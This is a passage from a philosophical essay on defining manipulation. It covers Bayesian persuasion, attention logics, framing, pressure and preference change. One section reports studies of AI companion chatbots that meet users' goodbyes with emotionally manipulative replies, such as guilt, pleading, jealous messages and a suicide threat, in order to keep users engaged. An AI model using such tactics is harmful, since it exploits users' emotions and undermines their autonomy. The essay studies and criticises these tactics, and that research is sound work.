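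The doctor can see in advance that she would do better to ignore the address. The baker can't see that the same is true of B, because his promise raises the payoff she can be sure of. A policy of ignoring information from interested parties would have saved her here, but it would also make her miss every useful offer from a landlord.

### Persuading a judge who knows the method

The baker did not know how B would behave. In the best-known economic model of persuasion, the person being influenced knows everything about the influencer's method and aims. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and regards the two possible mistakes as equally bad. She therefore convicts if she thinks the probability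 of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and the model assumes that she convicts.)

The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full result. The judge would acquit everyone if he investigated nothing, and would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty if he found out the truth in every case.

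His best investigation lies between these extremes. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

| Result of investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convicts |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquits |

When the result points to guilt, the judge knows that exactly half of such defendants are guilty, so she convicts. When it points to innocence, she is certain of innocence and acquits. She convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

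She makes no error in her reasoning. Her probability of guilt is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.3, where it started. Correct updating always preserves this average, so no investigation can raise it. But the prosecutor only needs her to reach 0.5, the point at which she convicts, as often as possible. He loses nothing when her probability falls to 0, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. If a result pointing to guilt left her probability above 0.5, he could redesign the investigation to point to guilt for a few more innocent defendants and still get his convictions.

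The investigation does not help the judge. Without it, she acquits everyone, which is right for the 70 innocent defendants and wrong for the 30 guilty ones. With it, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones, but she wrongly convicts the other 30, so she is still right about 70.

A judge who minded convicting the innocent more would be harder to influence. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least t, for any t greater than 0.3, the prosecutor's best investigation would produce convictions in 0.3/t of cases. At a threshold of 90%, he would get about 33 convictions out of 100, still more than the 30 he would get by always revealing the truth.

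The prosecutor passes both tests from the previous section. The judge ends with no false beliefs, and she never loses knowledge. He also meets the stricter requirement that an influence not lower a person's confidence in the truth on average. Before the investigation, she assigns the truth a probability of 0.3 for each guilty defendant and 0.7 for each innocent one, an average of 0.58 across all defendants. Afterwards the average is 0.7, but her decisions are no better.

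### Whether this is manipulation

One reply is that these cases are ordinary commitment and persuasion, so the tests are right not to count them as manipulation. Landlords often promise renovations to attract tenants, and people don't usually call that manipulation. Artemov and Prud'homme point out that legal and financial rules often require people to disclose accurate information but let them choose when to disclose it and what to emphasise. The baker still got more than she could have counted on before B spoke, and the judge was right as often as before.

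This reply is fairly convincing in the prosecutor's case. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe him as choosing what information to convey "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", but the judge knows this, and knows exactly how much weight the evidence deserves. The prosecutor can't suppress a result that goes against him. (In *Brady v. Maryland*, in 1963, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused.) He harms the 30 innocent defendants, but he has not manipulated them. One could still object to investigations designed this way, but for being unjust rather than manipulative.

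The reply is weaker in the landlord's case. A normal offer changes what the other person will get, but the landlord would have renovated the left shop anyway, so his promise only told the baker part of what he was already going to do. His influence on her would disappear if she learned one more fact, which he knows and which she would obviously want to know. Artemov's example, in which B lets slip that C is rational, does not involve a commitment.

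Suppose a second landlord makes the same true promise about the left shop but has not decided what he would do with the right one, so he has told A everything he knows about his plans. A's beliefs are the same in both cases, and all true, so a knowledge-state definition cannot distinguish the second landlord's conduct from B's. If only B manipulated her, every such definition is wrong. The match is closer than in Janice's case, because A has no memory of badgering that would distinguish the two episodes.

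A test for withheld information would compare what A knows with what she would have known if the landlord had told her everything. It would classify the first landlord as manipulative and the second as not, but it would also classify far too many other people as manipulative. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of persuasion include a school that adopts a coarse grading policy, such as awarding only "pass" and "fail". Employers then learn less about its students than the school could have told them, but the school is not thereby manipulating them.

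A narrower rule would require people to disclose only facts that would change the other person's choice. The school might still break it, since finer grades could change whom an employer hires. If a landlord knew that a competitor was letting a better shop, he would have to say so, which is more than most people would expect of him. We also could not apply the rule by looking only at A's knowledge. Learning that B would renovate both shops would change a cautious baker's choice but not an optimist's, so we would need to know how the baker makes decisions and ranks the outcomes.

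## Directing attention

Unlike the landlord, who told the baker something she did not know, the brother tells his sister nothing new about her two job offers. He can still get her to take the first one, as he wants, by repeatedly bringing up the commute.

Suppose she scores each feature of each job out of ten, with higher scores being better.

| | Commute | Hours | Pay | Total with equal weights | Total with commute counted double |
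|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 8 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 23 |
| Second job | 4 | 7 | 5 | 16 | 20 |

If she gives the three features equal weight, the second job wins by 16 to 15. If her brother's talk leads her to count the commute double, the first job wins by 23 to 20, although the six scores are the same.

He can change her choice without getting her to double the weight she gives the commute. If the commute has weight w and the other features keep a weight of 1, the first job scores 8w + 7 and the second scores 4w + 12, so the first job wins once w is above 1.25. A smaller shift is enough if she thinks more about the commute and less about the hours. If the weight on the commute rises by d and the weight on the hours falls by d, the first job scores 15 + 6d and the second scores 16 − 3d, so she switches once d is above one ninth.

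Her brother has given her no false beliefs and taken away none of her knowledge. If someone asked her, she would still say that the second job has much better hours.

She now ranks the jobs differently, which could be described as a change in her preferences. Whether her preferences have changed depends on how she would weight the scores after a quiet evening with them written out in front of her. If she would still give the commute double weight, her brother has changed what she wants, but if she would go back to weighting the scores equally, he has changed only what was on her mind. An observer may find it hard to tell which he has done.

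### Two descriptions of one fact

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. These are the same fact, but the patient might agree to the operation after hearing the first and refuse it after the second. Psychologists call this a framing effect. One plausible explanation is that each description makes her picture a different outcome.

The framework of runs and points cannot distinguish "90% of patients survive" from "10% of patients die". It treats a fact as the set of points at which it is true, and these two are true at the same points, so anyone who knows one knows the other. The patient's local state might record which words the surgeon used, but that is knowledge about the surgeon, and she knows the same about the operation either way.

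Logicians call the underlying problem logical omniscience. Kubono, Racharak and Tojo (2023) explain in *Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning* that standard epistemic logic assumes that someone who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. Applied repeatedly, this assumption makes her the idealised knower of Halpern and O'Neill's framework. Nobody could remind such a person of anything, and she could never overlook the hours while thinking about the commute.

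### Adding awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a repair in 1988. They gave each person an awareness set, which lists the sentences she can use in her reasoning, and distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Implicit knowledge is knowledge as the framework of runs and points defines it. Explicit knowledge also requires the sentence to be in her awareness set:

explicit knowledge of φ = implicit knowledge of φ + awareness of φ

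Because the awareness set contains sentences, it can include "90% survive" without including "10% die". The patient then knows the death rate only implicitly, and it doesn't affect her decision until somebody mentions it or she does the subtraction.

This works only if the rules for awareness sets are loose enough. Fagin and Halpern's general version allows a person to be aware of "φ and ψ" without being aware of "ψ and φ". Kubono and colleagues use a stricter rule, on which a person is aware of a sentence whenever she is aware of all the basic facts it mentions. Under this rule, if the model treats dying as not surviving, anyone aware of survival is also aware of death, and the model again cannot represent the framing effect.

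Awareness sets can also represent an extreme version of the brother's influence. Suppose he talks about the commute so much that his sister stops thinking about the hours altogether. She still knows them implicitly, but she now compares only commute and pay, and the first job scores higher, 13 to 9. Kubono and colleagues outline how to add actions that make someone aware or unaware of something, and his talk would be an action that makes her unaware of the hours.

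In the original example, however, she keeps thinking about the hours but gives the commute more weight. All six scores are in her awareness set before and after he speaks, so nothing changes in the model. The set can't represent degrees of salience, or how prominent something is in a person's mind, because a sentence is either in the set or not.

### Attention as a filter on learning

An awareness set describes a person at one moment, whereas dynamic epistemic logic describes how events, such as announcements, change what people know or believe. It starts with the possibilities a person considers, adds a description of what happened and what she could observe, and calculates which possibilities remain. Several logicians have added attention to this calculation, usually as a filter on how much of an event a person takes in.

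In the first such logic, from 2016, a person pays attention either to everything or to nothing, and if she pays attention to nothing, she believes that nothing has happened. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, allow her to attend to some facts and miss others. Their main example is an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which viewers count basketball passes in a video, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through the game. Many people assume that what they did not notice did not happen, so Belardinelli and Bolander add default beliefs, such as the belief that there is no gorilla.

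If someone had set the counting task to hide the gorilla, these viewers would have a false belief, which a test for false beliefs could detect. Icard and Fervari likewise define misdirection as causing someone to misrepresent the world, so steering a person's attention among facts they already know does not count as misdirection.

*A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) extends the logic of attention to sentences of any complexity, including sentences about what other people believe or attend to. When an event reveals a set of truths, each person learns only those she attends to and believes the event revealed nothing else. In the paper's example, Ann reviews a job applicant's CV, which lists publications in leading journals and contributions to diversity. She attends only to the publications, so she learns nothing about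 the diversity work, though she believes she is paying attention to everything. An AI system that checks for bias reads her report and works out what she missed. The logic can also describe someone who listens to what one colleague says on a subject but ignores another who says the same thing.

This logic can explain how Ann came to overlook part of the CV. It can't explain what the brother does, because attention in it affects what people learn from an event, not how they use what they already know, and because no event changes what people are attending to. Ann's attention, for example, is the same after she reads the CV as before. The logic also has no degrees of attention and does not capture framing effects, since a patient in it who learns that 90% survive automatically believes that 10% die.

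### Attention as a budget

The 2025 logic puts no limit on how much a person can attend to at once, and Belardinelli and colleagues leave such limits to future work. An earlier logic, in Belardinelli and Rendsvig's *Epistemic Planning with Attention as a Bounded Resource* (2021), does include a limit. Each person has a certain number of units of attention, and she learns from a source of information by asking it questions, each of which requires some of those units. If she has enough, she uses the required units and learns the answer. If she has too few, she uses up what she has left without learning the answer.

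For example, suppose a client has three units of attention. Reading about a fund's history takes two units, as does reading about its fees. His adviser suggests that he start with the history. He does, and has one unit left, which is not enough for the fees. He has no false beliefs and knows more than he did before, but he has not learned that the fund charges 2% a year, which he would have learned if he had started with the fees.

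Belardinelli and Rendsvig compare their "attention actions" with the actions of standard dynamic epistemic logic. A basic epistemic action changes only what people know. Some versions add postconditions, which change the facts themselves. The comparison has three results:

- Attention actions can do everything that epistemic actions without postconditions can do.
- Some attention actions have no equivalent among epistemic actions without postconditions.
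- Epistemic actions with postconditions can do everything that attention actions can do, and more.

The second result has a short proof. Suppose that someone has k units of attention and asks a question that uses one, leaving her with k − 1. The amount of attention she has left is a basic fact in the model, and an action without postconditions does not change any basic facts. Such an action therefore cannot reduce her attention from k to k − 1.

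So epistemic logic can handle attention with standard tools, once the model treats the client's remaining attention as a fact that events can change. But a description of what the client knows about the funds would leave this fact out. Two clients could know exactly the same things about the funds, and only the one with more attention left could go on to learn about the fees.

Belardinelli and Rendsvig also study planning. They ask whether an algorithm can always determine whether any sequence of actions would produce a given pattern of knowledge, such as one person knowing a fact and a second person not knowing that the first knows it. No algorithm can do this in general, but one can if people have to ask questions to learn anything beyond an event's background information and every non-trivial question uses up attention. People then eventually run out of attention, and further actions soon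 stop having any effect, so the algorithm has only finitely many plans to check. A manipulator could not simply adopt this method, because the plan specifies what everyone attends to and the model assumes that everyone knows what everyone else is attending to.

The budget explains how someone can run out of attention before reaching an important fact, but the sister has already reached all the facts important to her choice. To represent that choice, a model would need a number for the current weight of each known fact and a rule for how events change those numbers.

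### An experiment on social media feeds

A field experiment provides evidence that changing the order in which people see things can change how they feel. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the ten-day experiment, which involved 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Science* published the final version in November 2025. The first version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives many of the details.

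All the participants were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. They installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude and partisan animosity, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship.

After three days without changes, the researchers altered some of the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 participants, they moved flagged posts further down the treatment group's feeds. In a parallel experiment, with the other 529, they added flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds did not change.

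Before and after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the opposing party, from 0 to 100. Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer flagged posts ended 2.11 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effects are small, and both intervals come close to zero, though Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect is equal to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. They took the final measurements a day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the effects lasted.

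Most participants (74.2%) said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience. "We didn't remove anything," one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University. The posts that the extension had moved down were still there for anyone who scrolled far enough, but few people did, and the treatment group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than the control group. In the parallel experiment, participants saw posts that the researchers had added. The treatment and control groups therefore read different things, which makes the experiment more like the case of an adviser choosing which truths to tell than the case of the brother's talk about the commute.

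The participants' beliefs may also have changed. Someone who sees fewer attacks on the other party will see fewer allegations against it, some true and some false, and may come to think that political hostility is less common. The main results cover feelings, emotions and engagement with the platform. The published data set (2025) also includes an index of "biased evaluation of politicized facts", based on four questions that participants answered before and after the experiment. This index is the closest thing to a measure of belief, but four questions could not show that the participants' other beliefs stayed the same.

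The experiment is therefore good evidence that a feed's ranking can affect how people feel about their political opponents without most of them noticing, but it is no evidence that the ranking does this without changing their beliefs. To test that, researchers could have participants read the same posts in different orders, check that they read them all, and measure the beliefs the posts were likely to change.

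Piccardi and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, in which switching users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This is another reason to think that the effect in Piccardi and colleagues' own experiment probably depended more on which posts they moved up or down the feed than on the reordering itself.

### Deciding what deserves attention

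All communication directs attention. Even a scrupulous comparison of two jobs has to mention one feature first, a surgeon has to choose some words, and a feed has to show its items in some order. To be useful, a definition of manipulation can't count every shift of attention. It has to distinguish drawing someone's attention to what matters from drawing it away, which requires a standard of what matters.

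Equal weights aren't a neutral standard, because their result depends on how we divide up the features. Suppose the sister splits "hours" into weekday hours and weekend hours, and gives each the scores that "hours" had before, 2 for the first job and 7 for the second. With equal weights, the second job wins by 23 to 17. Even if she counts the commute double, the second job still wins, by 27 to 25. Her brother would have to get her to give the commute more than double weight to change the result, even though the jobs are the same.

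The standard could instead come from the influencer. Suppose a friend talks about the commute just as much as the brother does, because she honestly thinks it is what the sister should worry about most. The brother thinks the hours matter more, and talks about the commute only to get his way. If people should direct others' attention only to what they themselves consider important, the brother breaks the rule and the friend does not. This seems right about the two of them, but it would excuse a brother who sincerely thought that nothing matters in life except a short commute. It is also hard to apply to a ranking algorithm, which may have no opinion about what is important. (Noggle's norm for attention, which tells people to focus on what is most relevant, likewise needs someone to judge relevance.)

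In some settings, a profession or a regulator can set the standard. A hospital could require surgeons to give both the survival rate and the death rate, which would be easy to check. But such rules require someone to decide in advance what matters. Nobody has done that for conversations between siblings, and it is not obvious who should do it for social media feeds or for nudges such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria.

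The most promising source is the person's own considered judgment, meaning the weights she would use if she had time to think and kept in mind everything she knows. The brother's talk seems wrong because it makes her choice reflect his emphasis instead of hers. This standard doesn't always give an answer. Some people have no settled weights until they have to choose, and a patient who has heard both descriptions of the operation may still go back and forth. When the standard does give an answer, that answer depends on more than what she knows.

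Suppose two women have the same two job offers, know the same facts about them and start out giving every feature equal weight. On reflection, the first woman would keep the equal weights. The second would count the commute double because long drives exhaust her, but she isn't thinking about that now. Someone then talks to both women about the commute in the same way, and both take the job with the shorter drive. The talk moves the first woman away from the choice she would make on reflection and brings the second closer to hers, although neither has learned anything new about the jobs.

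## Emotion and pressure

The brother influenced his sister through what was on her mind. People can also influence someone through emotion, as Mike did with Janice. A frightened person gives a danger more weight, a guilty person wants to make amends, and a flattered person wants to please whoever flattered her.

Sulking can put pressure on someone by making it unpleasant to refuse. When Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant, Gretel may feel the same as before about both restaurants. But if she insists on hers, she will have to spend the evening with someone who is sulking. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail also make refusing unpleasant.

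A guilt trip can work in either way. Janice might cancel her holiday because guilt makes her parents' worry seem more important than it did on Friday. Or her view of the holiday might stay the same, and she might cancel because it's the only way to stop feeling guilty. In that case the guilt is a penalty for refusing, like the sulk.

### How a sulk changes a choice

Suppose Gretel would rate an evening at her favourite pizzeria 7 out of 10 and an evening at Hansel's noodle bar 4. Left alone, she would choose the pizzeria. But Hansel will sulk if they go there, which would take 4 points off her evening and leave her with 3, so she chooses the noodle bar. She would give in to any sulk that took off more than 3 points.

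Gretel correctly believes that Hansel will deliberately sulk if she refuses. Hansel changes Gretel's payoffs, and she correctly works out the new ones, whereas the landlord's promise only told the baker about one of her existing payoffs. Gretel has no false beliefs and has lost no knowledge, so Hansel passes both tests from the section on knowledge states.

A test for false beliefs would detect his threat to sulk all evening only if he were bluffing. Gretel's belief that he would sulk all evening would then be false, because he would have cheered up as soon as the pizza arrived. If he would have carried out the threat, her belief would be true and the test would miss it.

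Nagging and peer pressure can also influence people without giving them false beliefs. A parent who expects her son to keep asking for a new phone until she buys one is probably right. A teenager who expects his friends to look down on him if he won't smoke is probably right too, since the friends pressuring him are the ones who would do it. Merely warning someone about disapproval is different. If Irving tells Tonya that her friends will disapprove of her plan, and they would have disapproved anyway, he did not cause their disapproval, and she may be glad to know about it.

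Making an option unpleasant for someone isn't always a tactic either. Imagine one Hansel who cannot hide his disappointment and another who could, but sulks to get his way. In both cases Gretel knows that he will be bad company at the pizzeria, and she has no opinion about why. Her beliefs are the same and all true, but only the second Hansel is using his mood to control her. If he alone manipulates her, a knowledge-state definition must get one case wrong.

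### Defining manipulation as pressure

Some philosophers have defined manipulation, or one form of it, as pressure too weak to be coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor, so he takes it. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion, and count them as manipulation.

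This account fits Hansel well. It does not fit the seller who scents her house with pine, because she puts no pressure on anyone. According to the encyclopedia, most defenders of the account claim only that pressure is enough for manipulation, and allow that some manipulation works without it. But even that claim is too strong. A library that charges a small fine for late books puts pressure on borrowers without coercing them, and hardly anyone would call the fine manipulative.

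Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) add a condition about intention. On their account, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer tries to get another person's agreement by putting deliberate, calculated pressure on whatever he thinks he can exploit in her motivation. His main aim is no longer to convince her, in good faith, that the action makes sense by her own assessment of the outcomes.

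If the library is exempt because it tells borrowers, in good faith, that they will be better off returning their books, Hansel could be exempt too. He could tell Gretel, just as truthfully, that given his mood she will have a better evening at the noodle bar. The condition also leaves out people who apply pressure without calculating. The mother who guilt-trips her daughter in Cohen's example seems manipulative even if she does it out of habit.

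Joel Rudinow (1978) first proposed that manipulation uses deception, uses pressure, or plays on a supposed weakness. He then argued that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the other person unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on a weakness. It does not count the library's fine as manipulation, because the library charges everyone the same amount and does not look for anyone's weakness.

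However, Mike relied on Janice's concern for her parents, which is not a weakness, and she could have resisted him. We could call any motive a weakness if someone can use it as a lever, but then an employer who offers overtime pay would be playing on his workers' weakness for money. The definition also doesn't explain what deception has in common with playing on a weakness. (Noggle has since proposed that both trickery and pressure work by inducing mistakes, with pressure relying on weakness of will.)

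Patricia Greenspan (2003) suggests that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception. This describes many real cases, such as Irving exaggerating how much Tonya's friends would disapprove. If it described all of them, every case would involve some deception, and a test for false beliefs would have a good chance of detecting manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, however, pressure and deception can occur separately. Friends who truthfully say they will disapprove are applying pressure without deceiving anyone, and a person can misdirect someone without pressuring them.

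### Whether emotions contain beliefs

A defender of knowledge-state definitions might concede that they can't explain sulking and still hope to explain guilt trips. On one philosophical view, an emotion includes a judgment. To fear something is partly to judge that it is dangerous, and to feel guilty is partly to judge that one has done wrong. Janice did nothing wrong by booking a holiday, so if guilt includes that judgment, Mike gave her a false belief.

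This defence is appealing because it also explains Barnhill's second story. In that story, Janice has embezzled money, so her guilt includes a true judgment, and Mike has not manipulated her by encouraging it. A definition based only on beliefs would then give the right answer in both stories.

Emotions often persist even when people judge them to be misplaced. A tourist on the glass floor of a tower may be willing to bet her savings that it will hold and still be terrified. Similarly, the daughter in Cohen's example feels guilty even though she knows she has done nothing wrong.

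The defender could answer that the tourist and the daughter hold contradictory beliefs. People sometimes do, but the logic of belief described earlier does not allow it, because the daughter would have to find plausible a situation in which she both has and has not done wrong, and no such situation exists.

A more complicated model could give her two sets of beliefs, one for what she would say on reflection and one for what her emotions imply. Her mother's remark would then count as causing a false belief of the second kind. But the second set would just be a record of her emotions, so a definition that used it would no longer classify influence by what she believes in the ordinary sense.

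The defence also does not cover pressure that involves no misplaced emotion. Gretel may feel only irritation with Hansel, which is a reasonable response to his behaviour. The parent who buys the phone may be tired of hearing about it and correctly think that buying it will bring some peace.

### Which appeals to emotion are legitimate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking as an example of influence that is not obviously manipulative, even when it tells people nothing new. Many countries put such portrayals on cigarette packets, including photographs of diseased lungs. The encyclopedia's other examples include appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask someone to imagine how he would feel if another person did to him what he is about to do.

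A smoker may know his exact risk of lung cancer and feel nothing about it. A warning photograph on a cigarette packet can bring his fear closer to the size of the danger. If a cigarette company put the same photograph on packets of nicotine gum to scare smokers away from a safer product, the fear would be out of proportion to the danger of the gum. This suggests that an appeal to emotion is legitimate when the emotion fits the situation.

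But Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, quotes Noggle's doubt that there is any objective standard for which emotions fit, since reasonable people disagree about whether something calls for anger or only annoyance. Noggle's 1996 paper uses the influencer's own standard instead. By that standard, a health minister who frightens smokers does not manipulate them if he sincerely thinks they ought to be afraid, but a cigarette company does if it frightens them about the gum while knowing that the gum is fairly safe.

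Werner shows that this excuses too many people. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student from an oppressed group in a way meant to frighten her, because he thinks she should ideally fear his own group. He also imagines Egon, who sincerely believes that other people should ideally feel whatever best serves Egon. By his own standard, Egon can never lead anyone astray, so on this view he can never manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts a milder version of this result. He says people who sulk for attention are not acting manipulatively if they sincerely believe they are entitled to it. By the same reasoning, Hansel would not be manipulating Gretel if he sincerely believed every turn should be his.

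Even with an agreed standard, a fitting emotion would not be enough. Suppose a man tells his partner that he will smash her piano if she leaves him for the weekend, and he means it. Her fear fits the situation, but only because he made the situation frightening in order to control her. The health minister did not make smoking dangerous. So we need to ask whether the fear is proportionate to the danger and also where the danger came from, which is a fact about the influencer's conduct. The source of the danger can't settle every case, since the library also creates the cost it warns borrowers about.

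### Companion apps that respond to a goodbye

Some apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when users say goodbye to these chatbots. In the first part of the study, they had a GPT model play the user in conversations on six apps. After four exchanges, the model sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

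Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. On average, 37.4% were across five of the apps, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. An earlier abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website gives 43% instead of 37.4%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by suggesting that leaving would hurt the companion.

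To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues asked American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered each person with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. The table gives averages for the 1,161 people in the analysis.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent after the reply | Messages sent |
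|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.60 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies had a statistically significant effect. The paper describes the largest as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that figure is so high partly because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about 80 seconds and three or four messages.

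The researchers also asked participants how they had felt when they read the reply, and tested statistically whether those feelings accounted for its effect. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing. Anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time, probably because people wrote briefly to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter less in a single short conversation with a stranger.

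So the experiment is good evidence that a manipulative reply can delay people who are trying to leave, but not that guilt trips by chatbots work. It also does not show that the replies worked without false beliefs. Someone who stayed to hear one more thing may have wrongly expected it to be interesting, and the researchers did not measure this.

Some people may have stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had sent at least one more message, and found that 42.8% responded politely and 75.4% repeated that they wanted to go. After the plea that Jessie needed them, more than half responded politely. One participant, faced with further pleas, reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so some may have felt that it would be rude to leave abruptly, even though they did not believe it would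 hurt anyone.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the offer to say one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity but not enjoyment. In the last experiment, people read a goodbye and a reply instead of chatting themselves. The plea and the grabbed arm made them more inclined to stop using the app, but the offer to say one more thing did not, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that wanted to keep users talking would therefore have most to gain from offering to say one more thing, which users mind least of these tactics.

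No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments yet. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an updated abstract for an April 2026 talk, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent. But recognising a tactic does not always protect people. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot responses, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants often overlooked flattery or treated it as normal. A minority accepted or even preferred tactics they had recognised, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

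Guilt may matter more to people who have used a companion for months. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that simulated distress draws on the urge to look after someone who is suffering. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon someone in need. He predicts that such tactics will work better on more attached users, but nobody has tested this. Chat logs offer only indirect evidence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the rest of a conversation tended to be more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. This correlation may arise because people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to express romantic interest.

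Interviews show what the guilt can be like. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. She thought he might need companionship more than she did, which is probably a false belief. But a man in the same study knew his companion was virtual and said, "I still feel that she exists." A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, also knew the system was artificial but felt responsible when it acted upset. A false-belief test might therefore detect the influence on the first user but miss it on the other two.

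Sixteen volunteers can't show how common any of this is. The companions' behaviour also did not always come from the app's design. When another woman tried to break up with her companion, it threatened suicide, but a different user had created it, based on a mentally ill character from a book. The threat frightened her even though she knew the companion was not a real person.

An AI companion can also impose a real penalty, as Hansel does. One participant's companion gave jealous replies when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend", which got a slightly better response. When she visited him, her phone showed notifications from the companion asking why she was with someone else. She could know that the word "boyfriend" would bring more complaints without believing that the software was jealous.

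## Changing what a person wants

Hansel's sulking made an evening at the pizzeria less pleasant, but it did not change Gretel's taste in food. If he had spent years teaching her to prefer noodles, he would not have needed to sulk.

Decision theory separates how likely a person thinks an outcome is, which is its probability, from how much she values it, which is its utility. To get the expected utility of an option, we multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and add the results. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

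Suppose Janice thinks her trip to Brazil has an 80% chance of going well. A good trip is worth 10 to her, a bad trip 0, and a week at home 6. The trip's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so she goes. The table shows two ways Mike could reverse her choice.

| | Chance the trip goes well | Utility of a good trip | Expected utility of the trip | Utility of staying home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
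| At first | 80% | 10 | 8 | 6 | Goes |
| Mike changes her beliefs | 50% | 10 | 5 | 6 | Stays |
| Mike changes her preferences | 80% | 7 | 5.6 | 6 | Stays |

Someone who saw only that Janice stayed at home could not tell which method Mike had used. But we could ask her how likely a good trip would have to be for her to go. At first, she would go if the chance were above 60%. This threshold stays the same if Mike changes only her beliefs, but rises to 6/7, or about 86%, if he changes her preferences.

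When Mike changes her preferences, her beliefs about Brazil stay the same. She has a new belief about herself, that she would rather stay at home, but it is true and doesn't reveal how she came to have the preference. A woman who travelled for years and gradually grew tired of it could have the same beliefs and utilities as a woman whose father praised her whenever she stayed in and turned cold whenever she went out.

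In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals". This can distinguish these two women because it concerns how preferences form, not which preferences a person ends up with.

Eric Cave describes a narrower kind of influence in *What's Wrong with Motive Manipulation?* (2007). In motive manipulation, one person gets another to act differently, without force, threats or fraud, by engaging a motive that is not among the things she cares about. For example, a man who does not want to see a play makes his companion late by triggering her compulsive habit of checking the stove. This changes what moves her at that moment, but she still cares more about the play than about checking the stove again.

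### Whether wanting something is believing it good

A defender of knowledge-state definitions could reply that Mike changed one of Janice's beliefs when he changed her preferences, because to desire something is to believe it is good. On this view, Janice used to believe that a good trip would be much better than a week at home, and now she believes it would be only slightly better. If her new belief is false, a test for false beliefs could detect what Mike did.

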